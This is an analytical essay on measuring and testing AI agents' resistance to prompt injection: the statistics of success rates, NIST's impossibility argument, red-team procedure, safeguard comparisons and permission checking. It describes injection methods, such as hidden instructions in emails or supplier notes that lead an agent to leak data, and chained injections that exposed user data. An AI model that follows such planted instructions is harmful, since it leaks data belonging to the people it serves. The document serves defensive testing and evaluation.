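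If attacks always succeed in one scenario and never in another, the average success rate is 50%, and the formula predicts that two attempts will break a scenario 75% of the time. The true figure is 50%, however many attempts the attacker makes. Putting the average rate into the formula overstates the effect of repeated attempts whenever scenarios differ in difficulty and attempts within each scenario are independent.

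The attempts may not be equally likely to succeed. Shade revises its attacks as it goes, which should make later attempts more successful than earlier ones. It could also get stuck on variations of an idea that doesn't work, which would have the opposite effect. Anthropic published figures for one attempt and for 200 but none in between, so outsiders can't tell how much each effect contributed, or when the successes levelled off.

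Adding safeguards cut the single-attempt rate almost in half, from 17.8% to 9.7%, but the 200-attempt rate fell only from 78.6% to 57.1%, or from 11 scenarios to eight. A company worried about occasional, untargeted attacks would care more about the first improvement, while one facing a persistent attacker would care more about the second and might find it disappointing.

These figures probably overstate the danger to ordinary users. Anthropic points out that Gray Swan's attacker was strong and had been optimised against Claude, and that the scenarios were simplified so that the model always came across the attack. Results also varied widely with the surface tested. In coding, Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.6, even with 200 attempts per scenario. In a browser test with ten attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded in 2.06% of 389 scenarios.

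### Later models and concentrated weaknesses

Later models do much better at computer use. Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did, so we can repeat the comparison. The third column gives the result of applying the formula to the second column, with 200 attempts per scenario.

| Model and surface | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken, according to the formula | Scenarios actually broken |
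|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | Almost 100% | 50% (7 of 14) |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 66% | 7% (1 of 14) |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 67% | 33% (13 of 40) |

The figure for Opus 4.6 in the second column is for an attacker with one attempt, and the others are averages over all 200. Opus 4.6 may also have faced a different version of the attacker, so the safest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A commentary on the next release, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports a further improvement in resistance to prompt injection.

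The two rows for Opus 5 show almost the same share of successful attempts but suggest different problems. In computer use, all the successes came from one scenario, where about 15 of the 200 attempts worked. In coding, they came from a third of the scenarios. A company that knew which kind of computer task was dangerous could perhaps avoid it, but a rare weakness that appears across many kinds of coding work would be much harder to avoid.

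Anyone relying on an average rate therefore needs to know how the successes were distributed. The expected number of independent attempts needed for a success is 1/*p*, which is about 13 in the one vulnerable scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%, but about 185 if calculated from the 0.54% average. In each of the other 13 scenarios, 200 attempts produced no success.

Anthropic calls this a "deliberately permissive threat model", because the attacker practises on the test scenarios themselves and gets many attempts at each. In real use, each failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice the attacker. If the company behind the email assistant blocked a sender after ten attempts, an attacker would still succeed about 54% of the time in a scenario like the vulnerable one. An attacker with 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

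### When no attack succeeds

Sometimes every attack fails. This happened when Anthropic commissioned a test of auto mode in Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code can ask the user to approve actions such as running a command. In auto mode, a classifier reviews each action instead and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A second safeguard scans the material Claude Code reads for hidden instructions. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026.

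Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test by Trajectory Labs, the contractor that also tested Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 prompt injection scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused serious harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

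This doesn't mean that the true success rate is zero. Statisticians often use the "rule of three" to work out how high the rate could be after a run of failures. If the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

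*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 720 attempts, the bound is 3/720, or about 0.42%. If the true rate were any higher, a test like this one would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time.

The weak point is the assumption that all 720 attempts were independent. Each scenario was run ten times, and a model that resists the first run will probably resist the other nine. If the repeats add no information, the test has only 72 independent results, and the bound rises to 3/72, or about 4.2%.

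The truth is probably somewhere in between. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + 9ρ. The 9 is one less than the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With ρ at 0.5, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the bound is 2.3%. We can't estimate ρ from this test, because that requires variation in the results and every result was the same.

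Trajectory Labs would therefore have learned more from new scenarios than from further repeats. To get the bound below 0.1% without relying on the repeats, it would have needed about 3,000 independent scenarios with no successful attacks.

An attack success rate of 0.42%, which a test of this size can't rule out, may still be too high. An attacker can send the same email to many people, and if each of 1,000 independent attempts had a 0.42% chance of success, there would be a 98.5% chance that at least one succeeded.

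A run of failures would also mean little if the attacks never worked on anything, but these attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. They worked in 5.83% of attempts with Codex's automatic review switched on and 19.03% with full access. OpenAI released a new version of the automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that this version could have done better.

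The test is much less informative about auto mode itself. When Trajectory Labs ran Anthropic's latest models without it, the average success rate was only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The difference between two successes and none could easily be chance, so this result should be attributed mostly to the models. Anthropic also says the results are best seen as a measurement of the underlying model, because Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser connection and didn't test the safeguards in either company's browser extension.

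### Attacks unlike those in the sample

The rule of three assumes that attacks are independent, but a more serious limit is that its bound applies only to attacks like those in the sample. Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against an older model, Opus 4.7. The attacks were therefore new to the tested models, but nobody had adapted them to those models or to auto mode.

Later in August 2026, a security researcher's targeted attack on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs, as Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because an attack written for one target isn't a random draw from Trajectory Labs' scenarios. Five runs of each version are too few to give a precise rate, but one or two successes would have been enough to show that the weakness exists.

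Anthropic had seen something similar in its own computer-use tests. Claude Opus 4.5 had resisted every attack by an earlier version of Shade when its reasoning was on, so Anthropic worked with Gray Swan on a stronger version. The earlier version's attack success rate was also 0% against Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, but the stronger version produced the 78.6%. The model and setting were the same in both Opus 4.6 tests, and the main difference was the attacker's skill.

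The coding results may be another example. Shade broke none of the coding scenarios with Opus 4.6 in February but broke 13 of 40 with Opus 5 in July. Opus 5 seems unlikely to be weaker, since it did better than Opus 4.8 on every surface. The test more likely got harder, although Anthropic doesn't directly compare the two versions of the test.

After a perfect score, testers should therefore look for a better attacker. If they can't find one, the score becomes more persuasive. Repeating the old attacks another thousand times would lower the statistical bound but wouldn't address the main source of doubt.

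### Large collections with few different attacks

Companies sometimes describe a test by the number of attacks it used. Under the rule of three, doubling *n* halves the bound, but only if the attacks really differ. Research published in November 2026 suggests that large collections can be mostly the same few attacks reworded.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two published tools that generate prompt injections automatically, running both on a small model, Qwen3-4B, across 560 practice tasks. PISmith looked far better, breaking 68.75% of the tasks and collecting 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

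Developers often use such collections to train a model to resist attacks, so He and colleagues trained a model on each one. They then tested both models against three kinds of attack that neither had been trained on. Against the most successful of the three, the model trained on the larger collection failed in 47.5% of tasks and the one trained on the smaller collection failed in 27.5%.

He and colleagues tried two training methods on two models, and the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four cases:

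| Model and training method | Trained on the larger collection | Trained on the smaller collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 25.0% |
| Llama-8B, copying correct behaviour | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct behaviour | 12.5% | 15.0% |

The test had only 40 tasks, so three of these gaps amount to one or two tasks each. Only the first gap is large, at 19 failures against 11, and even that could be partly luck. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the researchers chose tasks which simple attacks had already broken on an unprotected model. This makes the percentages much higher than they would be for typical tasks. The evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a stronger defence is better than the evidence that it makes the defence worse.

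Repetition is the explanation that He and colleagues favour. Both tools earn a reward for each success, so a tool that has found one working strategy can keep earning rewards by reusing it across tasks. Both also have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, which a tool can vary without changing its strategy.

To check this, He and colleagues used a language model to identify the strategy behind each successful attack. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the strategies collected so far accounted for a separate set of attacks. If the tools had kept finding relevant new strategies, the score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's score stalled or fell after the first two of nine rounds, while its collection of attacks kept growing. The scores are rough because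 a language model did the grading, but they fit the explanation.

He and colleagues studied training, but repetition should cause the same problem in testing. If a company reports that its product resisted 7,000 attacks, and these are rewordings of ten strategies, the evidence may be closer to ten independent results than to 7,000. The rule of three gives a bound of 0.04% for 7,000 results, but the bound for ten is 26% (using the exact formula, because the rule is less accurate for small numbers).

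Testers can reduce the problem by grouping similar attacks before they count them. Anthropic removed duplicates before choosing the attacks for its Gray Swan benchmark, for example. But two attacks can use the same strategy in mostly different words, so software that compares only the text will miss some duplicates. Reports would be more informative if they gave the number of different strategies as well as the number of attacks.

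### Vassilev's proof

Testing can't cover every prompt, and according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), no fixed, finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. NIST announced in June 2026 that Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, had proved this.

The proof adapts a famous result in logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent, finite set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin that concerns the length of computer programs. The main definitions are:

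- Ω is the set of all prompts. Vassilev first considers an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length, so Ω is infinite.
- Π is the organisation's policy, and Γ is the set of prompts that the policy deems unacceptable and blocks.
- *C* is a checker, which takes a statement *T* and a proposed proof of it. It returns 1 only if *T* is true and the proof is valid. Vassilev treats all guardrails as checkers.

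Vassilev first shows that Γ is infinite. If it were finite, it would have a longest prompt, but adding a harmless sentence to it would produce a longer one that is still unacceptable.

Let *n* be a large number. The statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits" is true for infinitely many prompts *x* in Γ, because Γ is infinite, only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt.

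A program could search through every prompt in Γ and every possible proof, in order of length. As soon as the checker accepted a proof of the statement for some prompt, the program would output that prompt and stop.

Most of this program stays the same whatever the value of *n*, and writing down *n* takes only about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, or 20 bits when *n* is a million. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is therefore shorter than *n* bits. If it ever stopped, it would have output a prompt that supposedly no program of that length can output. So it never stops, which means the checker never accepts a proof of the statement for any prompt, even though the statement is true for infinitely many.

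So for every checker there is a true statement that it can't verify. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

This last step is hard to accept as it stands. The checker can't verify a statement about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without knowing that length. The prompts in the argument also come from Γ, which by definition contains prompts that the policy already blocks. Proving that a checker can't establish some fact about these prompts doesn't show that any of them gets through.

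The broadest reading of the claim also has a simple counterexample. A filter that blocks every prompt is finite and impossible to evade, but it makes the product unusable. Any correct version of the claim has to require that the system stays useful, and the theorem contains no such requirement.

Vassilev's less formal argument is more convincing. Guardrails depend on interpreting what a user means, and language is ambiguous. A question about how people break the encryption that banks use might come from a historian, a student or a thief, and the text alone may not show which. With a finite set of rules and endless ways to phrase a request, some harmful requests will probably look innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point, that a model has no access to the purpose behind a request. This argument and the long record of successful attacks give good reason to expect that any general-purpose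 chatbot has weaknesses its testers missed, though they don't prove it mathematically.

### Systems with bounded inputs

Real models limit the length of their inputs, so the set of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev has a second theorem that covers this case and has the same conclusion. It assumes that there are far fewer guardrails than possible prompts and that the system has access to every program that can output a string of the permitted length.

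The proof has two cases. In the first, every prompt that the policy blocks can be output by some program of *n* bits or fewer, so the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt. Since a checker never verifies a false statement, the theorem holds trivially, without showing a weakness in the guardrails. In the second, at least one blocked prompt needs a longer program, and Vassilev repeats the original argument.

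When inputs are bounded, a large enough *n* always leads to the trivial case, because a program can output any prompt by containing a copy of it and so never needs to be much longer than the prompt. The original argument can still apply for smaller values of *n*, because modern input limits are so large. But it still has the same gap, since it concerns the length of programs and not whether a prompt gets past a filter.

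Because of the assumption about the number of guardrails, Vassilev's result also doesn't apply to very small systems. Suppose a reporting tool lets staff choose one of 20 departments, 12 months and five types of document, with no free text. It has 1,200 possible inputs, so a company could write a rule for each one and check them all. But anyone can send the email assistant an email with almost any content, so its possible inputs, though technically finite, are far too many to check this way.

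### What attacks cost and what they reach

A prompt that defeats an assistant's filters doesn't necessarily result in a theft. Vassilev's definition of guardrails is broad enough to include access controls and approval steps, but no prompt can make an assistant send mail when the assistant doesn't have permission to.

The proof also does not establish how hard successful attacks are to find. Vassilev points out that it gives attackers no method for finding them. It would apply equally to a model that fails on the first attempt and one that resists skilled attackers for years, a difference that matters greatly to companies. Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 are both vulnerable in principle, but Shade succeeded in 11 computer-use scenarios against Opus 4.6 and in one against Opus 5.

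Vassilev advises red teams to keep searching for new attacks, developers to keep updating the guardrails against what the red teams find, and companies to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. According to NIST, the aim is to make finding new attacks take more resources than attackers have. The updated guardrails are still finite, so on Vassilev's account they still have weaknesses, but attackers may have to start their search again.

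That depends on what the updates cover. If most of a red team's thousands of discoveries are the same attack in different words, blocking them may barely hinder an attacker, because any other strategy would still work. The duplicates can make both the test and the update look more thorough than they are.

Finding an attack can take far more effort than reusing it. Vassilev compares new attacks on AI to "zero-day" exploits, which use software flaws that the defenders don't yet know about. In traditional software, finding and using these flaws has often taken the resources of a state. But once someone finds one in one company's system, others soon exploit it in any system that shares the weakness. Similarly, an attack on a popular model might take a specialist months to develop, after which others could copy it with almost no effort. Testers who report how many hours or attempts a success took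 are measuring the first attacker's effort. Once the attack is public, that figure is no longer a useful guide to how much effort later attackers need.

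## Testing the deployed system from end to end

A system-level test of the email assistant attacks the finished product, with its filters and real permissions in place. It can reveal flaws that are absent from a test rig, like those in Semantic Kernel, and it shows whether an instruction that fools the model also causes a leak. It takes more work than testing a model, and the results are harder to interpret.

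### The steps of a system test

Several organisations have published guidance describing roughly the same procedure. The most detailed is *AI security testing* by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, by Grzelak, Olive and Pande, describes Google's approach, and Singapore AISI's guide explains how to set up a test and interpret the results.

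Testers first need a copy of the product to attack. Singapore AISI recommends accessing it the way users do and reproducing its tools, filters and memory. Memory matters because an email an assistant read last week may affect the summary it writes today. Testers also have to isolate the copy from live systems so that a successful attack doesn't send real mail. Isolation can conflict with realism, because an imitation mail server can't leak anything real but may also lack the real server's flaws. OWASP tells testers to report whatever they left untested as a finding in itself.

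The next step is to list the system's parts. Grzelak and colleagues recommend an inventory of data, models, controls and systems, and how they depend on one another. OWASP adds every place where outside material can enter, such as users' requests, retrieved documents, tool output and messages from other agents. Testers will probably never attack an entry point missing from the list. For the email assistant, the obvious entry point is the body of an email, but attachments, calendar invitations and shared files can carry hidden instructions too.

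Before attacking anything, testers should confirm that each control works in ordinary use. Otherwise, as OWASP points out, they can't distinguish a control that failed under attack from one that never worked. For example, if someone left off the setting that makes the assistant ask for confirmation before sending mail, an attack that sends mail doesn't show that the confirmation step can be bypassed. Testing ordinary use also shows how much the safeguards interfere with legitimate use. A filter that removes every email containing a link would stop many attacks, but it would also remove a lot of newsletters and invoices.

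Each entry point then needs its own attacks. OWASP recommends sending them by the route that real untrusted material takes, so that the same filters apply. For the email assistant, testers would send an email from outside instead of pasting its text into a prompt. With stored documents, they would first check that the assistant's search finds the planted document, because the attack can't test the model if the text never reaches it. OWASP also counts it as a failure if the search returns a colleague's private file to someone with no right to see it, even if the model declines to quote the file. It recommends separate tests of single messages and long conversations, since a model that refuses a request at first may comply ten turns later.

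Some controls are easier to test without the model. OWASP suggests sending forbidden requests straight to the software that checks permissions. If that software allows a forbidden request to send mail, and the only protection is a sentence in the standing instructions telling the model not to send it, a prompt injection could get around that protection. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model given untrusted text may produce any output, including any private information it has received. Testers who send forbidden requests directly apply this assumption, and they can check some permissions completely because the list is finite.

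Ordinary software tests also work for filters that follow fixed rules. Grzelak and colleagues give the example of checking that text contains only a safe subset of formatting. A filter that is itself a language model is less predictable. They warn that hostile text can pass through the main model and affect a second model that judges its answers.

An end-to-end test also covers the people who monitor the system and approve its actions. Google's red teams check whether the company's security staff notice an attack and respond properly. OWASP recommends testing whether urgent wording or a large number of requests can make the people who approve an agent's actions less careful. An employee who has approved 40 harmless emails may well approve the next one without reading it. OWASP allows a company to accept an attack that succeeds but sets off an alert, if the response would be fast enough to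 limit the harm. A fast response would rarely help with leaked email, because the email can't be taken back.

After testing the parts, testers look for weaknesses that can be combined. In one Microsoft operation, the team used a prompt injection to learn about the system's internal functions. The team used another injection to get the model to write a script that called those functions, and running the script gave the team private user data. A tester who found only the first weakness might have rated it as minor.

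The last step is to repair the flaws and test again. Singapore AISI suggests naming failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall success rate, and repeating the cycle until they stop. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can introduce new risks, so testers should do more than repeat the attack that worked last time. If the company stops a leak by adding a filter, for example, testers should also check that the filter hasn't broken the confirmation step.

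### Microsoft's operations

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI Red Team had carried out more than 80 operations covering about 100 products, which included models, plug-ins, copilot assistants, and other applications and features. In 2021 the team mostly tested the security of applications. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Microsoft began connecting language models to tools and databases, and the team increasingly tested for harmful content too. It still looked for stolen data, leaked passwords and ways to run unauthorised code.

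Bullwinkel and colleagues report that applications built on the same model can be vulnerable to very different attacks, depending on the rest of the application. They also found that simple techniques often worked as well as mathematical attacks, which calculate how to change an input to produce a chosen output. The mathematical attacks usually need full access to the model, which most commercial products don't provide. A research team could therefore spend months perfecting an attack that no outsider could carry out on the product.

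One video-processing application had a flaw that model testing would miss. It used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, with a known flaw that let a malicious video make the service request information from Microsoft's internal resources. This could potentially give the attacker greater privileges. The flaw had nothing to do with how the model interpreted the video, so a safer model wouldn't have helped. Microsoft updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access, which should limit the damage if someone finds another flaw in FFmpeg.

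Bullwinkel and colleagues mention a similar case in which other researchers worked out parts of private conversations with GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot from encrypted traffic. The encryption hid the words but not the length of each token, and from those lengths the researchers could reconstruct many of the replies. The only remedy was to change how the services sent their data.

The other four case studies are mostly about the behaviour of models, though the rest of the system matters in some of them. In one, a model that reads images usually refused a harmful request typed as text but often complied when the same kind of request appeared in a picture. A product that accepts only text would not have this weakness. In another, the team connected a language model to speech software to show that it could run a phone scam from start to finish. In the remaining two, the team examined how a chatbot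 treats people in distress and whether an image generator reinforces gender stereotypes. For the image generator, the team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand.

This is good evidence that model-only testing can miss serious flaws, since one example is enough to show that. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Bullwinkel and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate their advice and don't count how many attacks on models failed against the finished products.

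### Claude Opus 4.8 with and without safeguards

Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, show how much the system around a model can affect security. In a browser, prompt injections succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The safeguards included probes that look for injections.

For this test, Anthropic had professional red-teamers create attacks in 129 web environments that it had kept out of the models' training. Each environment allowed ten attempts. Anthropic counted only attacks that reached the model, and a program checked whether each one achieved its goal.

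Anthropic ran different tests for coding and for computer use. In these tests, the automated attacker Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario. All figures below are with thinking on.

| Surface | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, safeguards off | Scenarios broken, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 31.5% | 0.5% | 81 of 129 | 5 of 129 |
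| Coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Computer use | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |

The safeguards cut the success rate by a factor of 63 in the browser, by a factor of about three in coding, and by less than a third in computer use. With 200 attempts, they made no measurable difference in computer use. The number of scenarios with at least one success rose from seven to eight with the safeguards, but only because one attempt succeeded in a scenario where all 200 had failed without them. Someone who knew only the browser result would greatly overestimate how well the safeguards work elsewhere.

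The rows aren't a fair ranking of the surfaces, because the attackers and scenarios differed. The browser looks the most dangerous without safeguards, but that may be partly because people wrote those attacks to replace an older set that had stopped working.

The browser attacker adapted in real time, as the technology news site VentureBeat says, but only while the red-teamers were developing the attacks against an earlier model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic then reused the attacks on Opus 4.8 and acknowledges that they may miss weaknesses specific to it. An attacker who practised on Opus 4.8 might therefore exceed the 31.5% success rate, and one who also practised against the safeguards might exceed 0.5%. Reusing the attacks also favours Opus 4.8 in comparisons with Opus 4.7, which the same attacks hijacked in 40.0% of attempts without safeguards.

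VentureBeat points out that the lower figure, 0.5%, applies to Anthropic's own products, such as its Chrome extension, and that the API provides the model without those products' safeguards. A company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 4.8 can't assume it has the same protection. Its rate could also differ from 31.5%, because its instructions, tools and permissions would be different from those in Anthropic's test.

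News coverage can easily blur the distinction between the model and the deployed system. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios, but that result was for Anthropic's own software with auto mode on. Without safeguards, the rate for Opus 5 was 3.70%, which is much lower than Opus 4.8's but shows that the model alone has not solved the problem.

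### Later models

Anthropic published more comparisons in September 2026, in its card for Fable 5.1. The coding comparisons use a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The browser test has 110 environments, again with ten attempts at each. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with thinking on, first without safeguards against prompt injection and then with them.

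| Model | Coding, stronger attacker | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2.64% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% → 18.21% | 0.18% → 0.18% | 2.09% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% → 15.76% | 2.25% → 1.46% | 0.28% → 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% → 34.09% | 2.50% → 1.93% | 6.04% → 0.09% |

In the first two columns, the probes are the only safeguard. The browser tests used auto mode, which adds the classifier that reviews actions. Anthropic points out that an attack then has to get past both the probes and the classifier. This may be why the browser results are so much better, though the attackers also differed.

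Safeguards can greatly reduce the success rate of attacks without stopping a persistent attacker. With the probes on, the stronger version of Shade still broke 36 of the 40 coding scenarios against Fable 5.1 and all 40 against Opus 5. Anthropic treats these results as a stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks.

The same safeguard also helped some models much more than others. The probes stopped about four-fifths of the successful coding attacks on Opus 5 but only about a fifth of those on Sonnet 5. As a result, Sonnet 5 was the most resistant model without the probes, but Fable 5.1 was the most resistant with them. Testing the models alone would not have shown how the deployed systems ranked.

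For the same reason, how well a safeguard works with one model is a poor guide to how well it will work with another. VentureBeat reports that Meta tested two of its safeguards on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 agent tasks, and that together they cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. A company that added them to a different model couldn't count on the same tenfold reduction.

### Finding the part that failed

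When an attack on a deployed system succeeds, testers may not know which part to repair. Anthropic's coding tests of Fable 5.1 are an unusually clear example, because the model under attack was often a different model.

In the September tests, Anthropic left on the cybersecurity safeguard that diverts requests to Opus 4.8, so that the tests would match what users encounter. With the original version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the coding requests that received a valid response, and 9.77% of those attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

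The pattern was the same with the stronger attacker. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests and accounted for every successful attack, which implies that roughly 89% of the attacks it received succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests without a failure. The safeguard against people using the model for hacking had made the product more vulnerable to these attacks by routing requests to a less resistant model. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

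Earlier results for Opus 5 suggest how much a fallback can affect the outcome. In Anthropic's July card, the original Shade succeeded in 0.56% of coding attempts against Opus 5 and broke 13 of 40 scenarios. In September, with the fallback included, it succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and broke 27 scenarios. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of those requests. The rate for Sonnet 5, which had no fallbacks, stayed at about 0.3%, so the increase for Opus 5 probably came from the fallback rather than a harder test.

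The results still don't show that Fable 5.1 itself can resist any of these attacks. The safeguard may have diverted the most dangerous requests to the fallback. Gray Swan had also trained Shade on earlier Claude models, so its attacks may have suited Opus 4.8 particularly well. On Gray Swan's separate benchmark, where the attacks came from people, the success rate was almost the same for the fallback (0.06%) and Fable 5.1 (0.07%). To find out how much the fallback adds to the risk, testers would have to send the same requests to both models.

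Anthropic could trace the failures because it had recorded which model answered each request. A customer who saw only the final action would probably have blamed Fable 5.1. Singapore AISI recommends reading logs and testing components separately when a system does badly. If the email assistant leaks a message, testers need to know whether the leak happened while it was using a tool, which might call for tighter permissions, or while it was writing its answer, which might call for a better output filter.

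Testers also need to explain why an attack failed. If an email with a hidden instruction went to the spam folder, the test is evidence about the spam filter, and an attack from a trusted supplier's account could still work.

### Testing with safeguards on and off

A strong filter can make a product look secure while the model behind it is easy to fool. In the browser test from May, with safeguards on, Opus 4.8 had the lowest attack success rate of the four models, at 0.5%, compared with 2.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale. With safeguards off, the rate was 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview.

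The first comparison matters most to users of the protected product. The second becomes important if an attacker learns to evade the filter, if a faulty update switches it off, or if another company uses the model without it. Security would then depend more on Opus 4.8's own resistance, which is much lower.

The usual remedy is to run the same attacks with the safeguards on and off. The test with them off measures the model's own resistance, the test with them on measures the product's, and the difference indicates how much the safeguards contribute. This comparison can also show that a safeguard isn't worth keeping. Anthropic used to add a reminder to files that Claude Code had read, telling the model to consider whether the contents were malicious, but removed it after finding that it no longer gave any model a measurable security benefit.

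Testing each version of a safeguard can be just as informative. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported a browser attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Testing only the product with the old safeguards would have given a respectable figure without showing that almost all of the resistance came from the model.

This approach works only if some attacks get past the model. In computer use, two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded with the probes off, and the rate was the same with them on. That is too few successes to tell whether the probes help. Testers could learn more about the probes by trying them on a weaker model, though the result might not carry over to the stronger one.

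Testing every combination of safeguards takes more work as safeguards are added, because each one doubles the number of configurations. Four safeguards that can each be on or off give 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 configurations, and five give 32. Testers can save effort by running the system with every safeguard on, with every safeguard off, and with each one turned off by itself. That takes six runs for four safeguards, but it may miss problems that appear only when two particular safeguards are off together.

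Even then, the results apply only to the configurations that the testers ran. Even a small change can matter. With safeguards on, turning off thinking in Opus 4.8 reduced the success rate of browser attacks from 0.5% to zero. Singapore AISI considers results from different deployments hard to compare and calls for shared reporting standards. The company behind the email assistant can't safely rely on another company's results, even if both assistants use the same model, because the other assistant may have stricter permissions or a better filter.

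Limited access also restricts what the company can test. It can switch off its own mail filter and confirmation step, but usually not the safeguards that the model's developer runs. It would have to ask the developer for results with those safeguards off and find out which of them protect the version it is buying.

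## What can be checked completely in a deployed system

When part of a product is a finite list, such as the email assistant's table of permissions, testers can check every entry and get a complete answer. They can't try every email that might reach the assistant, so even many failed prompt injections don't prove that none would succeed. Several recent designs for agents therefore move as much of the security as possible out of the model and into parts that can be checked completely.

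### Finite lists and open-ended parts

The email assistant's finite parts include its tools, its users' roles, the permissions of each role, the passwords and keys it holds, the network addresses it can contact and the rules on which actions need approval. People wrote these lists or configured the software that contains them, so testers can obtain and go through them.

Prompts, emails and documents are open-ended, and so is the meaning of a permitted message. Software can check whether the assistant is allowed to write to a supplier, but nobody can list every sentence that would reveal a trade secret.

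Suppose the assistant has 12 tools, four roles and three classes of data (public, internal and confidential). Each combination raises a question, such as whether a temporary worker may use the forwarding tool on confidential mail. The number of questions is

12 × 4 × 3 = 144

Testers can write down the right answer to each of the 144 requests, send the requests straight to the software that checks permissions, and compare its answers with theirs. This check is exhaustive, meaning that it covers every case in a finite, listed set. If every answer matches, no statistical bound is needed, because no case in the table is left untried. The result also holds whatever the model does, provided that every tool call goes through the permission software and that the software always gives the same answer to the same request. Ordinary code can usually meet the second condition, but a language model often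 can't.

The number of cases grows as the rules get more detailed. If the answer also depends on whether the recipient is inside or outside the company, there are 288 cases. If the answer depends on the exact address or an amount of money, there may be too many to list.

Testers can sometimes use logic to check every possible request without trying each one. Cedar is a language for writing permission rules, and *AutoCedar* describes a Cedar policy as a finite set of "permit" and "forbid" rules about who may do what to which resource. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. A compiler can translate the rules into formulas for a solver, a program that searches for a case satisfying them. A company that changes its rules can use the solver to check whether the new version allows anything that the old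 one blocked. The solver either finds an example or establishes that there isn't one.

### Why single steps are not enough

An agent usually takes several steps, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 12 tools, there are 12<sup>5</sup> = 248,832 sequences of five tool calls and 12<sup>10</sup>, or about 62 billion, sequences of ten. At one test per second, the five-call sequences would take about three days and the ten-call sequences nearly 2,000 years. These figures ignore what the assistant writes in each call.

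A sequence of permitted steps can add up to something forbidden. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted and the auditor is an approved recipient, so a check of this step alone finds nothing wrong. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that Cedar keeps no memory of earlier requests, so Cedar by itself would have the same difficulty.

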